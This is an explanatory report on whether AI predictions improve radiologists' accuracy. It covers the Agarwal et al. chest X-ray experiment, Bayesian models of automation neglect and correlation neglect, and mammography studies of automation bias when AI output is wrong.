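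Agarwal and colleagues measured the effect of showing the predictions mainly by the distance between a radiologist's probability and the correct answer. If a radiologist gave a finding a 70% probability, the error was 0.30 when the experts judged the finding present and 0.70 when they judged it absent.

| | Distance from the AI's probability | Error | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray alone | 0.212 | 0.226 | 154 seconds |
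| Change when AI is added | −0.040 | +0.003 | +6 seconds |
| Change when history is added | −0.001 | −0.009 | +8 seconds |

When shown the AI's predictions, the radiologists moved their probabilities 18.3% closer to them, but their average error barely changed (+0.003, standard error 0.004). The true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from a fall of about 0.005 to a rise of about 0.011. Even a fall of 0.005 would be only about 2% of their error, so a small sample is not a good explanation for the missing benefit.

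Seeing the patient's clinical history cut the radiologists' error by 4.0%. Combining the history with AI predictions brought no gain beyond their separate effects. The radiologists took about 4% longer to read X-rays with AI.

### Help and harm that cancel out

Radiologists can move their estimates towards those of a more accurate source without becoming more accurate, as in the case of two invented patients. Neither patient has the finding, so a lower probability is always better.

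| | Radiologist alone | AI | Radiologist with AI | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 5% | 45% | 15% | +0.10 |
| Patient B | 40% | 5% | 30% | −0.10 |

In both cases the radiologist moves ten points towards the AI. This makes a nearly correct answer worse for patient A and improves a doubtful one by the same amount for patient B, so the average error stays at 0.225.

The actual results followed this pattern. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by the AI's prediction and found that seeing it reduced the radiologists' error when the predicted probability was below 20%. When the prediction was in the middle of the range, where the AI was unsure, both the radiologists' probability estimates and their follow-up decisions got worse. There were too few cases at the top of the range to say much.

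The researchers also sorted the readings in designs 2 and 3 by the radiologist's answer without AI. AI helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that the finding was absent.

This second comparison has a weakness because people's answers vary a little from one reading to the next. A very confident answer will often be followed by a less confident one, even without new information. Since most findings were absent, this drift would look like harm among confident readers and like help among unsure readers, whose next answer would tend to be lower. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, warn of a similar illusion in data from 140 of these radiologists. Sorting by the AI's prediction avoids the problem because the prediction for a given X-ray never changes.

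The harm from uncertain predictions is more revealing because a radiologist who gave every prediction its proper weight, ignoring useless ones, would on average do at least as well with them as without them. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of their own readings.

The AI's probabilities may also have been too high. In design 1 they averaged about 31%, while the experts judged the two main findings present in only about 16% and 13% of cases. AUC doesn't measure this kind of error because it depends only on how cases are ranked. A radiologist who trusted a prediction of 40% might have raised a probability that should have stayed low. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the average effect of AI was still zero after the researchers rescaled the radiologists' probabilities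 to match how often the experts found disease.

### Would a different reference standard change the result?

Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis with other standards, because five experts can be wrong and a 50% cut-off turns some close calls into firm answers. Two of these standards replaced the Mount Sinai experts with the average answer of the other radiologists in the experiment. The last column gives the change in error, and its standard error in brackets, when radiologists saw the AI prediction with the X-ray rather than the X-ray alone.

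| Source of the correct answer | Share of radiologists the AI outperformed | Error without AI | Change with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, cut-off at 50% (main analysis) | 78% | 0.226 | +0.003 (0.004) |
| Experts, cut-off at 30% | 78% | 0.250 | −0.001 (0.004) |
| Experts, clear cases only | 61% | 0.138 | +0.007 (0.004) |
| Experts' average probability, no cut-off | Not given | 0.183 | −0.006 (0.003) |
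| Other participants, with clinical history | 43% | 0.214 | +0.008 (0.004) |
| Other participants, X-ray only | 48% | 0.208 | +0.019 (0.004) |

Agarwal and colleagues describe their results as qualitatively robust to these changes, which is fair for the claim that AI brought no large average benefit. The change in error with AI ranged from a fall of about 3%, when the researchers used the experts' average probability without a cut-off, to a rise of about 9%.

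The claim that the AI outperformed most radiologists is less secure, because it depends on whose answers are treated as correct. When the AI was graded against the pooled answers of the other participants, it did slightly worse than the typical radiologist. That standard may favour the humans, since their fellow participants set it. The Mount Sinai experts are more specialised, which is a good reason to prefer their answers as the standard.

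The benefit of the clinical history also depends on who set the standard. The experts had read the history, so a radiologist who had also read it was more likely to reach the same answer, whether or not that answer was right. When the standard came from participants who had seen only the X-ray, the history no longer reduced error (a change of +0.003 instead of −0.009).

None of these standards is proof of disease. If the AI detected something all five experts had missed, it would be scored as wrong, and so would a radiologist who followed its advice. Agarwal and colleagues reply that definitive tests are often missing or done only on selected patients. For example, only imaging, chest surgery or an autopsy can establish that a heart is enlarged. They also argue that patients would benefit if diagnoses moved closer to the combined view of several experienced specialists.

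This is a reasonable defence of the standard, and the FDA often accepts similar ones, but the experiment still measures agreement with experts.

### Memory, order and money

The radiologists in design 2 saw each patient four times, so they might have remembered the AI's earlier predictions. The researchers found no sign that an AI prediction shown in the first session moved a radiologist's answer towards it in the second, although a prediction had a clear effect while it was on screen.

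They also analysed only the first condition each radiologist worked under in designs 1 and 2, before practice or fatigue could matter much. AI again produced no detectable gain, but this check used far fewer readings, so it could have missed a moderate one. More convincingly, the average effect of AI was about the same in all three designs. In design 3, the radiologists didn't improve with AI even though they had the advantage of a second look.

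The $120 bonus made no detectable difference to accuracy. Radiologists who could win it moved somewhat further towards the AI's predictions than those who couldn't, although chance may explain the difference. If the radiologists had failed to benefit from the AI simply because they weren't trying, the bonus should have improved their accuracy.

### Two findings, sliders and a model from 2019

The AI gave predictions for more than a dozen findings, so readers may suspect that the researchers focused on two because those suited their argument. The researchers had registered their plans in advance, which limits such selection but doesn't rule it out. In January 2022, *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, 2022) listed two main groups of findings for design 2: all findings, and all those with an AI prediction. The teleradiology version of *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence*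 (2022), which covers designs 1 and 3, added the broad findings with an AI prediction as a third main group in June, after design 2 had finished.

Showing radiologists the AI predictions barely changed their average error, whichever findings are counted. Across the 13 findings with AI predictions, the average error rose by 0.001, from 0.085. Across all the findings on the form, including those without a prediction, it fell by 0.001. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* counts yes-or-no answers instead of probabilities and finds a slightly better result, a gain of about half a percentage point over 15 findings.

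The AI's rank among the radiologists varied more by finding. It was more accurate than most of them on the main findings, but not on every finding. It outperformed 69% of them on airspace opacity alone and 89% on atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung), but only 43% on pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around the lung.

Radiologists normally write reports in their own words instead of setting a slider for each finding. To check whether the way they used the slider affected the results, the researchers replaced each probability with the midpoint of its verbal category, such as "unlikely" or "possible". The pattern of help and harm stayed the same.

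The researchers also compared the participants with the Stanford radiologists who originally reported on these patients, using software to turn the written reports into yes-or-no answers. On the two main findings, both groups disagreed with the experts about 19% of the time. Over a wider set of findings, the participants' error rate was 8.6%. The Stanford radiologists' rate was 9.0% if uncertain wording in their reports counted as a yes and 6.5% if it counted as a no.

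These checks suggest that the participants took the work seriously, but they can't show whether AI would help someone writing an ordinary report. A form with a question about each finding already reminds the radiologist to look for it, and AI may help in daily work partly by providing that reminder.

CheXpert is also an academic model from 2019, and radiologists today can use better ones. Agarwal and colleagues reply that it resembles later commercial products. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy*, a news report on a prospective study of four commercial systems, provides some support for this. None of the four improved radiologists' accuracy on chest X-rays, although some radiologists read 6 to 17 seconds faster per case.

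But Seah, Tang and colleagues found a large gain with a system whose AUC was well above CheXpert's. The better AI is a plausible reason for the difference, since the harm in the 227-radiologist experiment came from uncertain predictions, and a better model should make fewer of them. The studies used different readers and cases, which could also explain it.

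## Why did a more accurate AI not make the radiologists more accurate?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives each piece of evidence the weight it deserves and gives useless evidence none. For some patients, a wrong AI prediction will still mislead a radiologist who follows this rule. But over many patients, that radiologist can't expect to make worse decisions with the AI than without it.

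Seeing the AI's predictions didn't reduce the 227 radiologists' average error, and uncertain predictions made their decisions worse. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the radiologists giving the predictions too little weight and treating them as new evidence, even though they came from images the radiologists had already read.

### Adding up evidence in log-odds

The odds of a finding are the chance that it is present divided by the chance that it is absent, so a probability of 40% means odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67. Under Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. This ratio is how often the evidence appears when the finding is present, divided by how often it appears when the finding is absent. A ratio above 1 supports the finding, and a ratio below 1 counts against it.

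Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero at a probability of 50%, negative below it and positive above it. Each new piece of evidence adds its log-likelihood ratio to the log-odds, and this ratio is positive if the evidence supports the finding.

In an invented example, 15% of patients have a finding. A radiologist looks at one patient's X-ray and puts the probability at 40%. The AI then predicts 30%. Its probabilities are accurate, so 30% of patients who get this prediction have the finding.

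| | Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 15% | 0.18 | −1.735 |
| AI's prediction | 30% | 0.43 | −0.847 |
| Reader's own estimate | 40% | 0.67 | −0.405 |

The AI's 30% is twice the 15% base rate, so taken by itself it supports the finding, even though it looks like a reason for the reader to come down from 40%. It raises the log-odds from −1.735 to −0.847, a log-likelihood ratio of about +0.89.

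If the AI had examined something unrelated to the X-ray, such as a blood test, the reader should simply add the two numbers: −0.405 + 0.887 = 0.482, which corresponds to a probability of 62%. Two estimates below 50% can properly combine into one above 50% because each is well above the 15% probability for patients in general.

### Counting the same shadow twice

But the AI examined the same X-ray as the reader. If a shadow on the lung made the reader suspicious, it probably also raised the AI's prediction, and the reader has already counted that shadow. The reader therefore needs to know how often the AI predicts 30% among patients who already look suspicious to them. Suppose there are 1,000 patients, divided as follows.

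| | With the finding | Without it | AI predicts 30%, with the finding | AI predicts 30%, without it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 150 | 850 | 30 | 70 | 2.43 |
| Patients the reader puts at 40% | 40 | 60 | 10 | 20 | 0.75 |

Among all patients, an AI prediction of 30% is more common in those with the finding (30 of 150) than in those without it (70 of 850). But among patients to whom the reader gives a 40% chance of having the finding, that prediction is less common in those with the finding (10 of 40) than in those without it (20 of 60). This is because the AI usually gives a number higher than 30% to patients who have the finding and whose images look suspicious. Of the 30 patients given 40% by the reader and 30% by the AI, 10 have the finding, so the reader should lower the estimate from 40% to 33%.

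Agarwal and colleagues describe departures from correct updating with an equation that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980:

final log-odds = b × (AI's log-likelihood ratio) + d × (reader's own log-odds)

A reader who updates correctly has b = 1 and d = 1, and uses the AI's log-likelihood ratio for patients who look the same to that reader. Agarwal and colleagues define automation bias as b > d, where the reader gives the AI too much weight relative to their own reading, and automation neglect as b < d, where the reader gives it too little. A reader with b = d = 0.5 underweights both sources equally, so they show neither automation bias nor automation neglect.

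In signal dependence neglect, the radiologist misjudges the evidence itself by using the AI's log-likelihood ratio for patients in general (+0.89 in the example) instead of the ratio for patients who look like this one (−0.29).

| Reader | AI's log-likelihood ratio | b | d | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't see the AI | None | – | 1 | 40% |
| Updates correctly | −0.29 | 1 | 1 | 33% |
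| Automation neglect only | −0.29 | 0.26 | 1 | 38% |
| Signal dependence neglect only | +0.89 | 1 | 1 | 62% |
| Both, with the estimated weights | +0.89 | 0.26 | 0.88 | 47% |

The reader with both faults reaches 0.26 × 0.887 − 0.88 × 0.405 = −0.126, a probability of about 47%. The estimate has risen seven points when, given the evidence, it should have fallen seven. About one point of the rise comes from d being below 1, which pulls any estimate towards 50%. The rest comes from counting the AI's prediction as support for the finding.

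### Why underweighting alone is harmless

A reader who only underweights the AI arrives at a probability of 38%, between the starting point and the correct answer. If the reader orders a follow-up whenever the probability is above 35%, correct updating would cancel the follow-up for this patient. The underweighting reader still orders it, as they would have without the AI, so they miss the improvement but do no worse than before.

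Agarwal and colleagues prove that this holds in general when d = 1. A reader who moves in the right direction but not far enough changes a decision only when a correct updater would change it too. A reader who overweights the AI can change a decision that a correct updater would keep. With b = 2, the estimate of the reader in the example would fall to 27%, and with a cut-off of 30% the reader would cancel a follow-up that the evidence still justified.

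Whether the AI helps a reader who ignores dependence varies from case to case. If the AI's log-likelihood ratio for patients in general has the opposite sign to the correct ratio, as in the example, the reader adjusts in the wrong direction and the AI can only do harm. If the two ratios have the same sign and the general ratio is smaller in magnitude, the reader adjusts in the right direction without overshooting, and the AI helps. If the general ratio is larger, the reader may overshoot, and the AI can help or harm.

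So automation neglect could explain why the radiologists gained little from the AI. It can't easily explain why uncertain predictions made them worse.

### The estimates

Agarwal and colleagues estimated b and d using readings from the 68 radiologists who had read the same X-rays both with and without AI. The reading without AI gave the radiologist's own log-odds, and the reading with AI gave the final log-odds. Because people's answers vary a little between readings, they corrected for this noise using other radiologists' readings of the same X-ray.

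The researchers then compared three assumptions about how radiologists interpret the AI's prediction. The simplest is that radiologists compare the prediction only with the base rate, as if it were independent of their own reading. The other two allow for overlap between the prediction and that reading. The researchers tested these two by training a machine-learning model to estimate how often the experts found disease for each combination of AI prediction and unaided reading.

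| How radiologists treat the AI's prediction | b | d | J-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| As independent of their own reading | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.25 |
| Allowing for overlap on the finding in question | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.22 |
| Allowing for overlap, and also using information about other findings | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.27 |

Each version of the model implies that its remaining errors are unrelated to certain other quantities, such as the AI's prediction and other radiologists' readings. The J-statistic measures how badly the data violate this, so a lower value means a better fit. The version in which radiologists treat the AI as independent fits much better than either alternative (p < 0.001 for each comparison). In all three versions, b is well below d, so the radiologists appear to underweight the AI.

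The main estimates are stable. A different statistical method also gives 0.26 and 0.88, and including every finding with an AI prediction gives 0.26 and 1.07. In November 2025, Agarwal and colleagues reported 0.26 and 0.87 using a different machine-learning model.

### Checking the predicted errors

In 22.5% of assessments, the AI's log-likelihood ratio for patients in general had the opposite sign to the ratio that took the radiologist's own reading into account. In these cases, a radiologist who ignored the overlap between the AI's prediction and their own reading would adjust their estimate in the wrong direction. The table shows how seeing the AI's prediction changed the radiologists' error in these and other assessments, along with the changes that the equation implies for different kinds of reader. A negative number means that the AI reduced the error.

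| Expected effect on a reader who ignores overlap | Share of assessments | Observed change in error | Correct updating | Automation neglect only | Both mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 | −0.143 | −0.018 |
| Helps or harms | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 | −0.008 | +0.001 |
| Harms (moves the wrong way) | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 | −0.060 | +0.023 |

Only the version with both mistakes correctly predicts the direction of the change in every group. The average error, weighted by group size, rose by about 0.002 with AI. Correct updating would have cut it by about 0.077, roughly a third of the error without AI.

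The version with both mistakes matches the directions of the changes in error better than their sizes. Where the AI should help, error fell by 0.095, about five times as much as that version implies. Part of that fall may have nothing to do with the AI, because the groups depend on the radiologist's unaided answer, which can vary between readings.

Sorting by the AI's prediction avoids this problem and gives clearer support. When the AI predicted between 20% and 60%, the radiologists' average probability went up after they saw the prediction. Correct updating would have lowered it, and so would automation neglect alone. Of the versions compared, only the one with both mistakes produces the rise.

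### How secure is the explanation?

Agarwal and colleagues' preregistered plans didn't include this model or the way they compared its versions, so they could have chosen, even unintentionally, a method that favoured a neat result. The stable estimates make this less of a worry, but they all come from the same experiment, in which 33 radiologists from a single Vietnamese healthcare group supplied about 70% of the observations behind the main estimates.

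Calculating the correct update also assumes conditional independence, which here means that the probabilities a radiologist reports capture everything relevant that the radiologist's reading shares with the AI's prediction. This may not be true. One radiologist might say 40% because of a faint shadow, and another because the image is blurred. The AI's 30% could be new information to one and repetition to the other, but the calculation treats them alike if their reported probabilities match. Some updates it classes as mistakes could therefore be reasonable.

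The experiment's measure of error can also make a better estimate look worse. Suppose the true probability is 40% and a reader correctly moves up to it from 20%. The reader's average distance from the yes-or-no answer rises from 0.44 to 0.48. A rise in error after an uncertain prediction therefore does not by itself prove that the reader made a mistake. The comparison with a correct updater matters more, because it uses the same measure on the same cases, and the correct updater's error fell.

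The evidence for automation neglect is weaker than the evidence that radiologists ignored the overlap. The main estimates use the radiologists' stated probabilities unadjusted, but disease may be present in only 20% of the cases a radiologist rates at 40%. When the researchers rescaled the probabilities to match how often the experts found disease, b rose to 0.60 and d fell to 0.64. Each has a standard error of 0.02, so little remains of the difference that defines automation neglect. Both weights are well below 1, so on these estimates the main error would be that radiologists' final answers stay too close to 50%, whatever the source of the evidence.

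Agarwal and colleagues describe their results as robust to this rescaling, and the version that treats the AI as independent does still fit best. But its J-statistic rises from about 3 to 93, which suggests that it no longer fits well. With the new weights, a well-calibrated reader in the invented example would go up to 57%, even further from the correct 33%. Radiologists' judgment of their own accuracy also seems to matter for how they use AI. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* finds that, among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more from AI.

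### Bad reasoning or a wrong picture of the AI

The radiologists may also have reasoned correctly from false beliefs about the AI, a possibility that Agarwal and colleagues leave open. Before starting, the radiologists had to answer a question about whether the AI used the clinical history as well as the X-ray, so they presumably knew that it used only the X-ray. But a radiologist could know this and still not know how much an AI prediction of 30% should change their own estimate of 40%. For that, they would need to know what the AI usually predicts for X-rays that look equally suspicious.

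The radiologists may also have taken the AI's percentages too literally. Another question was whether a prediction of 80% means that the AI predicts the finding in 80 out of 100 such cases. A radiologist could easily take this to mean that the finding is present in 80 of them. Because the AI's probabilities tended to be too high, a prediction of 30% may have been much weaker evidence than it appeared.

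Radiologists who combine evidence badly need practice combining it, while those who combine it well but misunderstand the AI need better information about its predictions, or an AI whose percentages match how often disease is present.

### Other rules the radiologists might follow

When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, radiologists lowered their estimates on average and became more accurate as a result. This could not happen if they let the AI raise their estimates but never lower them. Agarwal and colleagues therefore reject the clearest version of that rule, in which radiologists report whichever probability is higher, their own or the AI's. Radiologists might follow such a rule because missing a disease may lead to a lawsuit, and overruling an AI that flagged it could look especially bad in court. The same concern could still make them reluctant to lower their estimates.

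A more serious alternative explanation is averaging, in which radiologists simply move part of the way towards the AI's number. A radiologist who did this would improve when the AI correctly gave a low probability, and would often get worse when it gave a middling one to a healthy patient. That matches the main pattern in the experiment and doesn't require radiologists to calculate likelihood ratios. The two explanations give different results in the invented example, where a radiologist who moves a fifth of the way from 40% to 30% ends up at 38%, while the estimated equation gives 47%.

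Piccione and Rubinstein (2024) give some reason to take averaging seriously. They argue that people don't recognise that two weak positive signals of a rare event together make strong evidence for it. Someone who makes this mistake would not see how 40% and 30% could combine into 62%. Agarwal and colleagues tested a more flexible equation, and it put the boundary between following up and not following up in nearly the same place as their original one. This supports their original equation but is only indirect evidence against averaging.

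The most direct challenge comes from *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), where the "DGP", or data-generating process, is how the AI produces its output. In the study, 377 US residents judged from photographs whether people were over 21. Each participant gave a probability, saw an AI recommendation of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then revise their answer. This produced 60,252 pairs of answers from before and after the recommendation.

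Under Grether's equation, a given recommendation should move people most when they are unsure. For example, adding 1 to the log-odds takes someone from 50% to 73%, but only from 5% to 13%. But the participants who were nearly certain moved most when the AI contradicted them, and those near the middle moved less. Participants who thought the person was at least about 62% likely to be over 21 barely moved when the AI recommended "Over 21."

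Two simpler rules predicted the average answers better than the equation (p < 0.001 for each), even when Kovach and colleagues dropped the assumption that people ignore overlap. In the first, people move a fixed share of the way towards a typical belief that fits the recommendation. In the second, they move part of the way towards the nearest belief that fits it, so they don't change a belief that already fits.

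These results weaken the case for treating Grether's equation as a general description of how people use AI. They don't overturn the estimates for radiologists, because the participants were not experts and saw only a verdict, so they couldn't tell a strong recommendation from a weak one. The radiologists saw a percentage.

Kovach and colleagues also point out that there is no single correct way to respond to an AI if nobody has explained how its output relates to the truth, so whether radiologists give it "too little weight" depends partly on what they could have known. But better information may not be enough. About half of the participants learned how the AI had been trained and how often it was right, and their answers showed the same patterns as the others'.

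### Both mistakes in the laboratory

People also make both mistakes in experiments without AI. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) gave participants several pieces of information that partly repeated one another, and many participants counted the repeated part more than once. On a scale where 0 means fully correcting for the repetition and 1 means ignoring it, the median participant scored 0.68. In a version without repetition, the median was 0.05.

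Paying Enke and Zimmermann's participants more barely helped, as the median was still 0.65. The median fell to zero in a simpler version of the task, so participants could evidently correct for overlap when it was easy to see. A radiologist has a much harder task, because the X-ray doesn't come with a list of the features the AI used.

In *Not Learning from Others* (2026), Conlon, Mani and colleagues studied how much weight people give to information from someone else. In their first experiment, 500 people in Chennai, India, guessed how many balls in an urn were red. Some drew two sets of balls themselves, while others drew one set and learned about a second from a partner. Participants gave a partner's draws 54% less weight than their own, although both were equally informative. In a later experiment, they gave their partner's draws 41% less weight than their own even when they had watched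 the partner draw the balls.

In an online experiment with 4,489 people in the UK and US, participants gave a partner's information 17% less weight than their own. Most of this gap disappeared when they no longer had to click a button to make their own draws, which suggests that people overvalue information they have worked for. Radiologists could do the same, because they work to read the X-ray but receive the AI's number without effort. Conlon and colleagues name medical experts using AI as a possible case, but they didn't test it. In the experiment, 77% of participants believed that they had treated both sources equally, yet they still gave their partner's information 15% less weight. Asking radiologists whether they take the AI seriously may therefore show little about how much weight they give it.

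### When one mistake limits the other

In the invented example, a reader who only ignores the overlap reaches 62%, while one who also underweights the AI reaches 47%. Underweighting the AI limits the error because the reader gives less weight to evidence they have misunderstood.

In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) model a person who ignores the overlap between their own evidence and the AI's. This person can become less accurate as the AI becomes more capable, because a more capable AI supplies more evidence to count twice. This becomes possible when the person already has more than 1 − w/2 of the AI's evidence, where w is the weight they give the AI. That threshold is half for someone who gives the AI full weight (w = 1) and 87% for someone who gives it a weight of 0.26.

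Kong and colleagues also analysed data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help. These people gave the chatbot's information only 0.285 of the weight it deserved, close to the 0.26 for radiologists, but it still raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points. These data support the idea that people underweight AI. They are only weak evidence about whether people ignore the overlap between the AI's information and their own, because there was little overlap in this case.

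For chest X-rays, where the radiologist and the AI study the same image, the overlap is likely to be much larger. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more could then make some of their errors worse. If the reader in the example gave the AI full weight but still ignored the overlap, their estimate would rise from 47% to about 63%, further from the correct answer of 33%.

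## What do radiologists do when the AI is wrong?

When an AI is wrong, radiologists often make mistakes they would have avoided without the AI. The harm is most consistent when the AI misses disease. False marks on healthy tissue have misled radiologists in some experiments but made them more accurate in others.

An ordinary reader study contains too few AI errors to examine closely how radiologists respond to them. Researchers therefore either collect cases that real software got wrong or invent wrong answers and tell the radiologists that an AI produced them.

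### Wrong grades on twelve mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with the help of what looked like an AI system. The radiologists used the BI-RADS scale of suspicion, where 1 means nothing to report, 2 a harmless finding, 3 a probably harmless finding that needs another look within months, 4 a suspicious finding, and 5 very likely cancer. Categories 4 and 5 normally lead to a biopsy.

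The researchers controlled the AI's suggestions. The first 10 were all correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the system. For the next 40 mammograms, 12 suggestions gave the wrong category.

| Readers | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
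| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced readers chose the right category less than half the time. These readers averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that publishes the journal.

Nobody graded the same mammograms without a suggestion, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from wrong suggestions lowering accuracy and how much from right ones raising it. If the inexperienced readers would have been right 50% of the time on their own, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the right ones raised it by about 30. If they would have been right 75% of the time, the wrong suggestions lowered it by 55 points and the right ones raised it by only five. The 50% figure is plausible,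 since the senior radiologists in *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* scored about that without AI, although on a somewhat different measure.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, credits the experiment with strong internal validity, partly because it compares each reader with themselves. But each reader's two scores come from different mammograms. If the 12 with wrong suggestions were harder to grade, the readers would have done worse on them anyway. Difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole fall from 80% to 20%, but it could explain some of it.

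Readers can choose a wrong category other than the one the system suggested, so Dratsch and colleagues measured how strongly they followed suggestions that were too high. Inexperienced readers averaged 4.0 on this measure, moderately experienced readers 2.4 and very experienced readers 1.2.

All three groups also chose a wrong category about a fifth of the time when the AI's suggestion was right, so they rejected some good suggestions as well as accepting bad ones. Overriding the AI improved their accuracy only if they corrected more wrong suggestions than they rejected right ones.

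### The same X-rays with and without a wrong answer

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, compared radiologists' readings of chest X-rays with and without AI results. Six radiologists read 90 X-rays, half of them showing lung cancer, in four sessions at least a month apart. They had no AI in the first session, but in the other three each X-ray was labelled "Normal" or "Abnormal", and they believed the labels came from a new AI program each time. One of the researchers had actually chosen the labels, marking four cancers normal and eight healthy patients abnormal. The analysis left out one radiologist who didn't fully believe the cover story.

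Without AI, the other five radiologists missed those four cancers 2.7% of the time, where a miss meant not asking for a follow-up scan. When the AI wrongly labeled the cancers "Normal", they missed them 21% to 33% of the time, depending on how the AI's answer was presented. For the eight healthy patients, the rate of unnecessary follow-up rose from 51% without AI to between 81% and 86% with it.

The figures for missed cancers rest on only 20 readings per session, so their size is uncertain, but their direction is harder to explain away. Radiologists who see an X-ray for the second or third time should do better if anything, and they did do better where the AI was right. A general change in their willingness to ask for follow-up can't explain the direction either, because it would have reduced one kind of mistake while increasing the other.

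The setting may have made disagreement awkward, though. The experimenter read each AI answer aloud over a video call, and the radiologist had to reply aloud.

### Cancers that the software didn't mark

Research on this problem began with CAD. In the early 2000s, 50 readers in a British trial interpreted 180 mammography cases with and without a CAD program called R2 ImageChecker. On average, the program's marks neither helped nor harmed the readers. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied what readers did when the program failed. They assembled 60 cases, including 30 cancers. The program had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, put marks only in the wrong place on 11, and put no marks on nine.

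Twenty readers from the trial read these cases with the program's marks and found 52% of the cancers. The researchers hadn't planned a comparison, but this was so low that they had 19 other readers read the same cases without marks, and that group found 68%.

| Case | Correct with CAD | Correct without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Cancer, marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
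| Cancer, marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Healthy, with marks | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks | 94% | 88% |

Some of the unmarked cancers may have been impossible to see. After Alberdi and colleagues set aside six cancers that were probably invisible on the mammogram, readers found, with CAD, 33% of the remaining unmarked cancers and, without it, 54%.

In every row of the table, the readers with CAD recalled fewer women. They may have been more reluctant to recall anyone, since the researchers couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random. Reluctance affects borderline cases most, and the unmarked cancers were the hardest to find. Measured in log-odds, which allows for this, the gap between the groups is about 1.2 for unmarked cancers and between 0.5 and 0.8 in the other rows, so general reluctance could account for around half of the harm. A lack of training is a less likely reason,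 because the group with CAD contained more radiologists (12 of 20, against 6 of 19).

The readers had also learned from the earlier trial that an unmarked case was usually healthy. Each set of 60 cases in that trial had six to 11 unmarked healthy cases but only one or two unmarked cancers. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers. Nobody warned the readers about the change, and it was not obvious to all of them. Of the 10 who later filled in a questionnaire, five thought the marks were more useful than before.

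Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, ran a similar test with modern software and tracked the readers' eyes. Ten readers from the National Health Service's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later, they read them again with software from Lunit, which marked every region it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers the software had missed and 14 healthy women whose mammograms it had falsely marked. It was right about the other 26 cancers and six healthy women.

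On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from 10 cancers to five or six.

The eye tracker recorded fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers as linking the undetected cancers to "reduced search effort." But over a 25-second reading, the difference is less than one fixation, which seems too small to explain four or five missed cancers out of 14.

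In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists found cancer more accurately overall when they used AI. They also spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less time on the rest of the breast, which could lead them to miss a cancer outside the areas the AI has marked.

Alberdi and colleagues also had reason to think that some of their readers noticed a cancer, saw that CAD had not marked it, and decided that it was harmless. The program's makers intended it to draw attention to possible abnormalities, not to help readers judge them.

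### Why false marks often do less harm

Readers in the study by Taib and colleagues became more accurate on the 14 healthy women whose images the AI had falsely marked. Their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the typical reader correctly cleared three of the 14 women without AI and five or six with it.

A mark from the AI shows the reader where to look, and an experienced reader can often see that the spot is harmless. But when the AI misses a cancer, the reader has to search the whole image to find it.

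Readers also have good reason to discount marks and to be reassured when there are none. R2 ImageChecker placed about two marks per case, and fewer than one woman in 100 at a screening clinic has cancer, so almost all marks are false. A reader who does both will be right nearly every time, but will be less likely to catch a cancer that the software misses.

The scores beside the marks may also have helped. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy woman's mammogram on which the software placed three marks, two scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the 10 readers wanted to recall her when they read without AI, compared with two when they used it. A low score may have reassured readers about a spot that already worried them. If so, the software was hardly wrong about her, though the study counts its marks as errors.

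The study's result for false marks is less certain for two reasons. The readers had already recalled 11 of these 14 healthy women without AI, so they had far more room to improve than to get worse. They also all used the AI in the second session, and by then they may have become less willing to recall anyone. That could explain why they found fewer of the missed cancers and cleared more of the healthy women.

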